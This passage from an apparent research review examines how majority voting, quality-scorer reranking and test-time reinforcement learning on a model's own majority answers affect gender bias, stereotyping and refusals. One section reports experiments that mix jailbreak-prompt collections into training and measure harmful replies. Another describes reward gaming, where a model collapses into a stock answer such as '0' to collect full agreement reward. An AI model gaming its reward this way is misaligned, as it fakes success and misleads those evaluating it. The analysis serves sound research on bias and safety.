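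Mohapatra, Subbiah and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They propose using self-consistency with chain-of-thought to reduce gender bias, and report that it reduced the bias by 25% compared with a plain prompt and by 10% compared with a single chain of thought.

The experiments sampled ten answers from FLAN-T5 Base, a small Google model, at a temperature of 0.5. In most tasks, the model had to decide whether a word such as "doctor" refers to a man, refers to a woman or is gender-neutral. The right answer was "gender-neutral" unless the sentence gave the person's gender. The table shows accuracy in percent.

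| Task | Plain prompt | One chain | Ten chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations from the Gold BUG dataset | 45 | 55 | 61 |
| Occupations from Winogender | 37 | 52 | 58 |
| Occupations from natural sentences | 43 | 55 | 63 |
| Find the occupation in a Gold BUG sentence, then judge it alone | 62 | 75 | 79 |
| Find the occupation in a Winogender sentence, then judge it alone | 32 | 50 | 53 |
| Gold BUG sentences that reveal the gender | 82 | 84 | 85 |
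| Fill in a pronoun, Winogender | 37 | 52 | 62 |
| Continue a natural sentence with a pronoun | 16 | 20 | 21 |

The headline figures of 25% and 10% match the gains on the Winogender pronoun task, where accuracy rose from 37% to 52% and then to 62%. On that task, Mohapatra and colleagues asked the model for every pronoun that could fit and kept the answer that listed the most, rather than taking a majority vote. If nine answers were "he" and one was "he, she, they", a vote would return "he" and their rule would return the longer list. Because this method selects inclusive answers by design, the result is not evidence about consensus selection.

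The first six tasks did use a vote, taken over ten chains. Adding reasoning had already raised accuracy by 2 to 18 points, and the vote raised it by another 1 to 8 points over a single chain. In one example, a single chain labelled "soldier" as male, while the majority answer was gender-neutral. These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the vote, if the single chains were sampled at the same temperature as the ten used for voting.

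Another result suggests that something else may have changed between the two conditions. On Winogender sentences that leave the person's gender open, the model never answered "gender-neutral". It chose "female" in 20% of cases with one chain and 34% with ten, and Mohapatra and colleagues count this increase as a reduction in bias. Voting can raise the overall share of "female", the less common answer, if it leads narrowly on some sentences. But by the binomial formula, a vote over ten independent samples with two options could raise a 20% share to at most about 26% on average, or 28% if every tie went to "female". The rest of the increase must come from chance or from some other difference between the runs.

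The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a vote gave slightly more neutral answers than a single chain. They disagree about reasoning, which helped FLAN-T5 and hurt the three larger models. Reasoning does not consistently help or hurt across models. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B's BBQ bias score on ambiguous questions about age was 1.5 with reasoning and 7.7 without it.

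Mohapatra and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach masks the bias stored in the model without reducing it. For most tasks they report only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors became more stereotyped, as GPT-3.5's did on BBQ.

### Why separate chains reach the same stereotype

In arithmetic, mistaken reasoning chains tend to produce many different wrong answers, but a BBQ question has only two wrong answers, one of which matches the stereotype. In the experiment by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's errors with a single chain matched the stereotype, as did 85% of Llama 3's, so most mistaken chains give the same wrong answer.

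A model's written reasoning can show how it reaches a stereotyped answer. In *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, Wu, Nian and colleagues (2025) examined small models that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In one question, a Muslim and a Mormon flee the scene of a crime shortly before a bomb explodes, and the model has to say who probably planted it. The model first writes that the text doesn't reveal anyone's motives, then brings up an association between extremist groups and terrorism, and finally chooses the Muslim.

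Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each reasoning step on questions about age for bias, from 0 to 4. Steps leading to correct answers mostly scored 0, while those leading to wrong answers more often scored 2. They then gave the reasoning to ordinary instruction-tuned models, with and without the biased steps. Removing those steps raised accuracy in all four sets of questions. But the reasoning in every set had led to a wrong answer, so one would expect removing the passages that argued for it to help.

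In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) describe two recurring faults in reasoning chains. A chain may repeat a stereotype as its main justification or invent details that support a biased conclusion. Three people checked 300 chains that had ended in wrong BBQ answers, and found repeated stereotypes in 85% and irrelevant or invented information in 74%. Agreement between the three was only moderate, and the study doesn't give the rates for chains that ended in correct answers.

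These faults partly explain why sampling more chains may not help. If a model is asked whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable using a phone app, one chain might mention the grandfather's eyesight and another his lack of practice. The invented details differ, but both chains pick the grandfather. Majority voting counts only the final answers, so he gets both votes.

People's mistakes on BBQ seem to overlap much less, so a majority vote can remove most of them. Parrish and colleagues estimated that individual crowdworkers got 95.7% of a sample of 300 questions right, and that a majority vote among them got 99.7% right.

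Chains can also be biased toward the same option position, as in Ding's audit. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that swapping two options changed 40% to 67% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers with reasoning and 18% to 27% without it, depending on the category. A fair test of voting should therefore shuffle the options between samples.

### When "unknown" wins the vote

Majority voting makes the most common answer more frequent, including when that answer is "unknown". Suppose a model's answers to some questions are 60% "unknown", 30% stereotyped and 10% against the stereotype. The bias score for those questions is 20 points, and voting over enough samples reduces it to zero. If the answers to other questions are 60% stereotyped, 30% "unknown" and 10% against the stereotype, voting over enough samples raises the score from 50 to 100.

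If a strong model has nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, voting lowers its overall bias score from 23 to 10. If a weaker model has equal numbers of each, voting raises its score from 35 to 50. Voting therefore widens the gap between the models from 12 points to 40 without changing either model.

Category results from Anantaprayoon and colleagues partly fit the pattern that voting makes a model's most common answer more frequent. On questions about physical appearance, GPT-4o-mini usually answered "unknown", and voting reduced its stereotyped answers from 20.8% to 18.2%. On questions about nationality, GPT-3.5's most common answer was the stereotyped one, and voting increased its share from 44.5% to 47.6%. But Llama 3 also gave mostly stereotyped answers about age, and voting reduced them slightly, from 52.5% to 51.1%. Category averages don't show which answer is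 most common on each question.

Luo and colleagues found a similar split between two tests. On ambiguous BBQ questions, their two DeepSeek-R1 models were right 84.3% and 78.9% of the time with a single run. Self-consistency raised those figures to 88.4% and 83.4% and lowered both bias scores, from 6.6 to 5.1 and from 7.9 to 6.0. On StereoSet, which asks for the sentence that best fits a description of a person, single-run accuracy was only 57.2% and 54.3%, and self-consistency raised both bias scores, from 5.1 to 6.1 and from 6.3 to 7.2. The models chose "unknown" much less often on StereoSet, so a stereotyped answer was probably the most common one across runs on more of its questions. However, the increases are small, and the scores don't measure the direction of the bias, so they can't be used to tell how many more answers were stereotyped.

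A rise in "unknown" answers is an improvement only when the text doesn't answer the question. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) separates appropriate abstention on ambiguous questions from over-abstention on questions whose context gives the answer. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that voting did not cause much over-abstention. On BBQ questions with enough information to answer, self-consistency changed accuracy from 86.2% to 86.9% for one model and from 90.5% to 90.0% for the other.

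The pool of outputs can also be biased when the bias score after voting is low. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They calculated the BBQ bias score once from the most probable answer to each question and once from the full probabilities. If the probabilities match how often the model would give each answer, the first score is what a vote over unlimited samples would produce, and the second is what random sampling would produce on average. The difference between them is then the effect of selection.

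The top answer from Jev, a commercial model, was "unknown" on 99.5% of ambiguous questions. Its bias score was lower for top answers than for full probabilities in all 11 categories, including age, where the scores were 2.9 and about 7.6. On a question about who spoke proper English, Jev gave "unknown" a probability of 64%, a judge 36% and a line cook 0%. A vote would nearly always return "unknown", while a single sample would be the judge about a third of the time.

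In five other decision models, by contrast, the top answers were at least as biased as the probabilities. The difference was largest for Clef-flash on disability, where choosing the top answer raised the bias score by 13.8 points, to 59.6. Clef-flash answered "unknown" to only 40% of ambiguous questions overall. These models mostly answer without written reasoning, so the comparison may not apply to majority votes among reasoning chains.

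Neutral answers have an advantage in these tests because they all count as votes for a single option, "unknown". In free text they can be worded differently, so a vote that needs exact matches would split them.

Luo and colleagues applied self-consistency to free text, using 1,000 openings of Wikipedia sentences from BOLD. GPT-4o judged 79.0% of one model's single continuations to be free of stereotypes, compared with 81.8% with self-consistency. For the other model, the figures were 75.5% and 77.8%. With 1,000 prompts, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues describe the method as returning the most frequent answer, but two continuations of a sentence are rarely identical, so the gain can't be credited to any particular rule for measuring agreement.

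## Choosing translations with a trained quality scorer

A trained quality scorer is a separate model that reads a source sentence and one translation of it, then returns a rating. Many translation systems use one as a reranker and keep the candidate with the highest rating:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} f(s, y)$$

where $s$ is the source sentence and $f$ the scorer. Nothing in this formula compares the candidates with each other, so the scorer can favour a trait that most of them lack. If eight of ten translations make a doctor a woman and two make the doctor a man, a vote on gender returns a woman. A scorer that rates masculine wording slightly higher may return a man.

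### Translations that differ only in gender

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 scorers for such a preference. Seven were models trained to rate translations, from the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families. The other four were general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to give a score from 0 to 100.

The test used English sentences with two professional translations, one masculine and one feminine but otherwise identical. When the English doesn't specify the person's gender, both translations are equally correct and should get the same rating. Zaranis and colleagues divided the feminine rating by the masculine one, so a ratio below 1 means the scorer rated the masculine version higher.

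Most scorers rated the masculine versions significantly higher in most of the eight target languages. This preference grew with model size in the CometKiwi family and among the three open language models. Most scorers also rated gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, but this result is harder to interpret because neutral wording sometimes requires changing more than a word or two.

A ratio close to 1 can also mean that the scorer doesn't distinguish between genders. Mistral 7B had an average ratio of 0.996, but when the preceding sentence revealed the person's gender, it gave the correct and incorrect versions the same score 85% of the time.

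In another test, the English sentence stated the gender, so only one version was right. CometKiwi 22 rated the wrong version at least as high as the right one in 11% of cases, and its error rate was on average 1.7 times as high for women as for men. Ten of the 11 scorers made more errors for women. The exception, CometKiwi 23 XXL, also made more errors for women when Zaranis and colleagues replaced the human translations with output from Google Translate.

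Extra context lowered the average error rate but didn't help women. When the gender was clear only from the preceding sentence, Zaranis and colleagues gave the scorers that sentence, either in English or in translation. With the translated sentence, CometKiwi 22's overall error rate fell from 28% to 19%. The rate fell from 32% to 10% for men but rose from 25% to 28% for women.

### Filtering by a threshold

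The effect of a small difference in ratings depends on how a system uses the ratings. Developers often use scorers to clean training data, discarding every translation rated below some threshold. Zaranis and colleagues tried this with CometKiwi 23 XXL on the English-to-Italian pairs whose English source leaves gender open. A threshold of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the feminine ones.

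In a collection with equal numbers of both, that filter would lower the feminine share from 50% to 45.7%. Only the gendered words can account for the loss, because each pair is otherwise identical. If many ratings lie close to the threshold, slight differences in rating can lead to large differences in how many versions of each kind are kept. The filter keeps a version rated 0.81 but removes one rated 0.79, although the ratings differ by only 2.5%.

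The figures cover one scorer, one language and one threshold, so the gap could be smaller or larger elsewhere. They also don't carry over directly to reranking, which has to choose one of the two versions.

### Reranking 50 candidates

*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with an English sentence about telling "all those adventurers" something. An ordinary scorer gave 0.7605 to a Spanish translation with the masculine "aventureros" and 0.7467 to the same translation with the feminine "aventureras". If these were the only candidates, picking the higher score would always select the masculine version, despite the small difference.

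In a real pool, differences in vocabulary and grammar also affect the ratings. Suppose they add random variation that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the scorer still deducts 0.0138 for feminine forms. One feminine candidate would then beat one masculine candidate 42% of the time. With 25 of each, the winner would be feminine about 35% of the time, because winning a large pool takes an unusually high rating, and a small deduction makes such ratings much harder to reach. Drawing more candidates therefore increases the effect of this deduction, even when the pool is evenly split.

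Zaranis and colleagues tested reranking with TowerInstruct, the translation model that Manna and colleagues and Rescigno and colleagues also studied. For each English sentence that did not specify gender, they sampled 50 translations, excluding any token with a probability below 2%, and kept the one that the scorer rated highest. They compared the results with those of greedy decoding, averaging over six target languages.

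To measure gender, they checked whether each output contained words found only in the feminine human translation or only in the masculine one. The match score is feminine matches minus masculine matches, apparently in percentage points. They measured quality with COMET-22, a trained metric that compares an output with a human translation.

| Method | Quality against feminine translation | Quality against masculine translation | Match score |
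|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 86.73 | 88.45 | −45.67 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 22 | 87.66 | 89.39 | −46.84 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL | 87.46 | 89.11 | −43.47 |

All three methods produced far more masculine translations than feminine ones, and reranking barely changed this skew. One scorer increased it by 1.17 points and the other reduced it by 2.20, so the claim in Zaranis and colleagues' introduction that reranking amplifies gender bias is true of only one of the two scorers they tried. Shifts this small might be due to chance.

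Surprisingly, reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL gave less masculine output than reranking with CometKiwi 22. Of the two scorers, CometKiwi 23 XXL had favored masculine versions more strongly in the paired test with open gender, and it was the one that filtered out so many feminine translations into Italian.

The choice of baseline may explain this. Greedy decoding, like beam search, favours the more probable gender, so the 50 samples probably contained more feminine forms than the greedy output. If a random pick from those samples had a match score of −35, both scorers would have amplified the skew, CometKiwi 22 by about 12 points and CometKiwi 23 XXL by about 8. At −45, CometKiwi 22 would have increased the skew slightly and CometKiwi 23 XXL would have reduced it slightly. Without the score for a random pick, we can't tell whether either scorer amplified the skew.

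A scorer's preference also has no effect when every candidate has the same gender. For example, OPUS-MT's translations of the mechanic sentence with "they" were all masculine. After Staliūnaitė and colleagues debiased the model, all its Ukrainian samples were feminine, so a scorer's preference would again have no effect.

### When a trained metric measures agreement

Minimum Bayes risk selection can also use a trained model to measure similarity between candidates. The choice then depends both on what is common among the candidates and on whatever the model scores highly.

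Suppose a pool of translations differs only in one person's gender, and a share $p$ of them is feminine. The metric gives 1 to a perfect match, deducts $d$ when two translations differ in gender, and deducts a further $c$ when the candidate it is rating is feminine. In a large pool, the average scores are

$$\text{feminine: } \; 1 - d(1-p) - c \qquad \text{masculine: } \; 1 - dp$$

so a feminine translation wins only if

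$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2d}$$

If the metric is unbiased ($c = 0$), the majority gender wins. If $d$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 0.01, feminine translations must make up more than 60% of the pool for one to win. If $c$ is at least as large as $d$, a masculine translation wins whenever the pool contains one. When changing the gender barely affects the metric's score, $d$ is small, so even a slight bias toward one gender can outweigh a clear majority.

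These values are invented, but there is good evidence that a metric's biases can distort the choice of translation. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) studied metric bias, in which choosing translations with a metric raises their scores on that metric and similar ones by much more than it improves the translations. They studied translation quality and did not compare social groups.

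Researchers sampled 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with various metrics. Selecting with MetricX improved the MetricX error score from 1.58 with greedy decoding to 0.66, but worsened BLEU, a word-overlap score, from 26.4 to 18.1. Human raters generally found translations selected with a single metric no better than those from greedy decoding, and for Chinese to English they rated the MetricX selections significantly worse.

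In one example, a seller says in Chinese that an item hasn't been shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics selected a translation saying that the seller didn't have it in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that such errors get selected partly because metrics such as MetricX compare candidates only with each other, not with the source sentence. A fluent mistake that appears in many candidates then counts as agreement. An unjustified "he" in most of the candidates would be favored in the same way, and even more so if the metric also scores masculine forms higher.

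Kovacs and colleagues got better results by combining metrics. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system kept the one with the best average rank. The best combination significantly outperformed greedy decoding in the human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues think this works because different metrics have different biases, which partly cancel out. Combining metrics is less promising for gender bias, since most of the scorers that Zaranis and colleagues tested were biased toward the masculine. Averaging them would probably preserve that bias, just as a vote among models preserves the errors they share.

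Metric bias also affects how researchers should judge the results. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found the same bias in language models used as judges. Selecting translations with a judge improved that judge's ratings but worsened the scores from dedicated translation metrics. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) therefore used CometKiwi 22 only to select translations and evaluated them with other metrics, plus human ratings for English to Japanese.

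The quality gains in the 50-candidate test may be overstated because COMET-22 is closely related to the CometKiwi scorers used to select the translations. The match score is more trustworthy here because it only checks for particular words.

### Correcting the scorer

Jang and colleagues designed FairQE to reduce gender bias in existing scorers without retraining them. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, first looks for words that bear on a person's gender. If it finds any, it rewrites the translation with other genders, changing only the words that need to change. The ordinary scorer rates all the versions. The language model then gives its own rating, under instructions that gender must not affect the score when the source leaves it open. The final rating combines the two:

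$$q = w\,q_{\text{LM}} + (1-w)\,q_{\text{scorer}}, \qquad w = \frac{B}{1+B}$$

For sentences with open gender, $B$ is five times the difference between the scorer's highest and lowest ratings of the versions, so the language model gets more weight when the scorer's ratings change more with gender.

Suppose the scorer gives 0.80 to the masculine version and 0.76 to the feminine one, with the neutral version in between. Then $B$ is 0.2 and $w$ is one sixth. If the language model rates both gendered versions at 0.95, their final ratings are 0.825 and 0.792. The gap shrinks from 0.040 to 0.033, but the masculine version still has the higher rating.

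This holds whenever both versions get the same weight $w$ and the same rating from the language model, because the gap is then multiplied by $1-w$, which shrinks it without changing its direction. A reranker choosing between two translations that differ only in gender would still always pick the masculine one. The correction helps when candidates also differ in other ways, because a well-worded feminine translation can more easily overcome a smaller deduction.

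FairQE moved the ratings closer to equality on average and made them more accurate. The table shows results with CometKiwi 22 as the ordinary scorer.

| Measure | CometKiwi 22 | With FairQE |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine-to-masculine ratio, average of six languages | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| Correct gender rated higher, Arabic | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Correct gender rated higher, German | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Correct gender rated higher, Hindi | 55.3% | 74.0% |
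| Overall agreement with human ratings, English to German | 0.743 | 0.812 |

Neutral translations still scored below gendered ones in all three languages tested. With the larger CometKiwi 23 XL as the ordinary scorer, the average ratio rose from 0.955 to 0.980, but in German it went from 0.991, a slight preference for masculine forms, to 1.022, a larger preference for feminine ones.

The sentence about adventurers shows how this overcorrection can happen. The language model flagged a gendered word in the feminine translation but not in the masculine one, probably because Spanish also uses "aventureros" for mixed groups. FairQE therefore left the masculine rating at 0.7605 and raised the feminine one from 0.7467 to 0.8420. The feminine version now leads by about six times the original gap, so a reranker would strongly favour it.

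Jang and colleagues tested FairQE on prepared pairs of translations and did not use it to choose from a pool of candidates. Cost need not prevent such a test, since they estimate that rating a translation costs just under a tenth of a cent, or about five cents per sentence for 50 candidates.

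## Training a model on its own majority answers

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model towards its own majority answers, so the vote affects the outputs the model will produce later. Voting or reranking alone changes which output a reader sees but leaves the model unchanged.

### From a vote to a training signal

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method for questions that come without an answer key. For each question, one round works as follows:

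1. The model samples 64 outputs.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each. The most frequent answer becomes the label, which stands in for the correct answer.
3. The program takes 32 of the outputs and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the rewarded outputs more likely and the others less likely.

The next round uses the updated model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes essentially the same loop.

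The update depends on how each reward compares with the average for that question. If 24 of the 32 outputs match the label, the average is 0.75, so the update weights each matching output by +0.25 and each of the others by −0.75. Some versions then rescale these numbers. If all 32 match, every difference is zero and the question has no effect, so training acts only on questions where the model's answers still vary.

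He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. If training on one round's label ran to completion, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its previous behaviour. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. A real update covers only part of the distance. But if every update raises the probability and the same answer keeps winning, He and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is correct. A single sample from the trained model then gives what a vote over many samples gave before. To measure amplification, the comparison has to be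 with samples from the model before training, because the candidate pool itself has changed.

The method can work very well on mathematics. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start, the labels were right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The rewards were more accurate than the labels because the model's wrong answers differed from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 3 and the model answers 5, 7, 9 and 9. The label, 9, is wrong, but the outputs ending in 5 and 7 still correctly receive a reward of zero.

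Questions with only two possible answers lack this protection. If the wrong answer wins the vote, every reward is wrong. This applies to yes-or-no questions about stereotypes and, in effect, to the choice between answering a request and refusing it.

### Harmful requests among the mathematics problems

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested how this training affects refusals. They used five small instruction-tuned models, two Qwen and three Llama, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, and mixed in about six requests that a model should refuse for every ten problems. They used 64 votes per prompt and trained for 250 steps.

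The requests came from three existing collections of prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. One of them, Llama Artifacts, was tuned against Llama 3 8B. Before and after training, Khattar and colleagues gave each model other requests from the same collection and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to label the replies as harmful or not.

The share of harmful replies is only a proxy for toxicity, since a reply can give detailed help with a crime and still be polite, and it does not measure stereotyping. Still, the experiment measures an unwanted trait before and after training on majority answers, which most studies of the method do not. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful reply.

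| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

The share fell in 13 of the 15 pairs of model and collection, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The average over all pairs fell from 30.5% to 14.9%, and two pairs accounted for more than four fifths of what remained.

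### Does the dominant behaviour win?

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own majority answers reinforces whichever behaviour was already more common, whether that was refusing requests or complying with them.

Twelve of the pairs began below 50%, and none of them rose. That is consistent with the conclusion, but also with anything else that made the models refuse more or say less. The three pairs that began above 50% are a better test, because they should rise if the conclusion is right. Only one did, from 82% to 94%. Another fell slightly, from 90% to 88%, and the third fell from 74% to zero.

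The last result is hard to explain by reinforcement of the majority. If an average of 74% of outputs were harmful, harmful replies must have been the majority on at least 48% of the requests. That minimum assumes that all the outputs were harmful on those requests and half were harmful on the rest. If the training requests were similar to the test requests, reinforcing the majority on each would leave the rate at 48% or more.

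Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Khattar and colleagues also ran an experiment without harmful requests in the training mix. The untrained models should be the same in both experiments, but their starting rates differ. Llama 1B starts at 0% on Llama Artifacts in one experiment and 18% in the other, and Qwen 1.5B starts at 76% and 82%. The only rise in the table, 12 points, is therefore weak evidence that this training can amplify harmful behaviour, though a fall of 74 points is far too large to dismiss as noise.

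### What counts as the same answer

According to Khattar and colleagues, refusals gained more than harmful replies because of how the program finds the label. It takes the final token of each output as the answer, which makes sense for a mathematics problem that ends in a number. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, so their final tokens match, while those of harmful replies vary. Refusals can therefore win the vote even when they are a minority of the outputs.

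In the pair that began at 74%, about 17 of 64 outputs for a typical request would be refusals. If the refusals all ended alike, their label would be the most common as long as no more than 16 of the 47 harmful replies shared an ending. Training would then reward the refusals and penalise most of the harmful replies, even though most outputs were harmful. The conclusion about dominant behaviour therefore needs amending, because training reinforces the most common label, which can belong to a less common behaviour.

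This explanation is plausible, and counting which label won each vote would test it directly. An experiment by Khattar and colleagues supports part of it. They gave no reward when the winning label was not a number, which in effect switched off training on the harmful requests. With this filter, the harmful share for Qwen 0.5B on JailbreakV-28k no longer fell. For that model and collection, then, the fall seen without the filter came from rewards on non-numerical labels, and the mathematics contributed little.

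In another variant, the program looked for a number in each output and recorded an empty label if it found none. A refusal and a harmful reply would both get the empty label if neither contained a number, so the vote could not favour one over the other. Yet in preliminary runs with Qwen 1.5B, harmful replies became even rarer as the share of harmful requests in the mix grew, though this pattern did not hold for every model and collection. One possible reason is that when the empty label wins, the rule penalises any output containing a number. Step-by-step instructions often contain numbers and refusals seldom do, so the models may have learned to refuse as a side effect of learning to avoid numbers.

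Matching by meaning would probably change the result again. He and colleagues list a method that groups outputs by meaning and rewards each one according to its group's share of the pool. If 74% of outputs gave similar harmful advice in different words, this method could put them in one group and reward them most. The choice of matching rule can thus determine whether the same model, trained on the same requests, becomes safer or more harmful.

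### Collapse into stock phrases

A model can also give fewer harmful replies because fewer of its replies are meaningful. Khattar and colleagues found that when training included harmful requests, some models began repeating the same phrases in response to unrelated mathematics problems. Llama 1B often called a question a classic problem and gave the answer as 0, even when that was wrong.

Rewarding agreement has a known weakness. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could answer "0" to every problem and collect the full reward, because all its outputs would agree. A stock answer like this would also look harmless to a safety classifier.

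Mathematics scores give a rough idea of which models collapsed into repeating one phrase for everything. Llama 1B's accuracy fell from 6.2% to 1.2% when the mix included WildJailbreak or Llama Artifacts, so a general breakdown may partly explain its lower rates of harmful replies. Qwen 0.5B's accuracy rose from 8.0% to 13.3% after training with Llama Artifacts, the mix that cut its harmful share from 74% to zero. It had evidently not collapsed into one phrase for everything, though it may have done so for requests outside mathematics. A breakdown in mathematics also does not necessarily make a model safer. Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 6.5% to zero with Llama Artifacts, but it still gave harmful replies to 88% of requests.

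All five models scored lower in mathematics when harmful requests were added to their training than when they trained on mathematics alone. Khattar and colleagues call this loss a "reasoning tax". It was small for Qwen 0.5B, whose accuracy rose to 14.8% with mathematics alone and to slightly less with harmful requests added.

### Mathematics alone, and ordinary instructions

To separate the effect of the harmful requests from that of training in general, Khattar and colleagues also trained the models on mathematics alone and on mathematics mixed with 50 everyday requests from the UltraFeedback collection. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on JailbreakV-28k after each kind of training.

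| Model | Before | Mathematics alone | With harmful requests | With ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 | 24 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Llama 1B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama 3B | 5 (4 in the last experiment) | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Training on mathematics alone had little effect here or on the other two collections. In 14 of the 15 pairs of model and collection, the share of harmful replies changed by at most 6 points. The exception was Llama 3B on WildJailbreak, where the share fell from 35% to 5%. It fell only to 16% when the training mix included WildJailbreak requests, so votes on those requests can't be the reason for the improvement.

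Training on ordinary instructions raised the share of harmful answers in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded the models for following instructions, so the models became more willing to follow harmful ones too. They cite earlier research in which further training on harmless material weakened a model's refusals.

It is less clear what the majority vote contributed. If every output complies with a harmless instruction, the vote can't reward compliance over refusal, and final tokens are a poor way to tell good replies from bad ones. Training on the same instructions with random rewards would show whether the vote matters.

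Whatever the cause, selection without training could not have made harmful replies to ordinary instructions more common, because the pools for those instructions presumably contained few or none. Training changes the model itself, so a trait can spread to prompts on which no vote took place. Checking the pools used in training for toxic or stereotyped outputs would miss this spread.

### When the majority label is wrong

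Several 2026 analyses examine how reliable majority labels are. All concern questions with a correct answer, mostly in mathematics, but the ways training goes wrong could apply to other traits.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by an unlucky sample from errors caused by a model whose most common answer is wrong. As in any majority vote, more votes guard only against the first kind. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 2025 AIME problems, agreement among the outputs rose to almost 100% while almost all the labels stayed wrong, and the model's accuracy ended at zero.

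Average accuracy can rise even as a model gets worse on many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two sets of problems, accuracy dropped on 21.6% of problems that the model could initially solve, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because the gains on problems it already tended to solve were larger. Stronger models got worse on far fewer problems, with Qwen3-4B declining on only 0.8% of MATH-500.

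Lin and colleagues also found that a correct answer can lose its early majority during training. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama 3.2 3B eventually got wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the same answer keeps winning, which did not happen on these problems. A model that refuses most harmful requests at the start could in principle lose that majority too.

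As a remedy, Lin and colleagues give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes while the winner is still changing from round to round. They also skip some updates once a contested answer has become dominant. With these changes, the share of problems on which Llama 3.2 3B got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. A similar rule might keep a less common pronoun from disappearing, but it would equally protect a common insult, because it depends only on frequency. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that with such safeguards, the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

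An outside check can break a model's dependence on its own majority answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and so gains more votes in later rounds, and uses a tool to verify answers before the majority is chosen. This suits calculations, but no comparable tool can determine whether a story relies on a stereotype. That check would need human judgement or another trained model, which may have its own biases.

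The amount of training material also matters. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems, but with 512 or more, agreement among the model's answers kept rising while accuracy fell. Even when 32 problems were chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong, training on them improved the model's accuracy on other problems. Khattar et al. used mixes of only about 130 prompts, so larger mixes might have changed their models more.

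### Errors that push in the same direction

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that a model can improve while learning from wrong labels because each update combines training signals from many questions. At normal batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76, but for 82% of those the combined update still made a correct answer more likely.

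Wrong labels do little harm if their pushes point in unrelated directions, because they cancel out. Wilson and colleagues show this for rewards flipped at random. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards is flipped, the expected update is

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G$$

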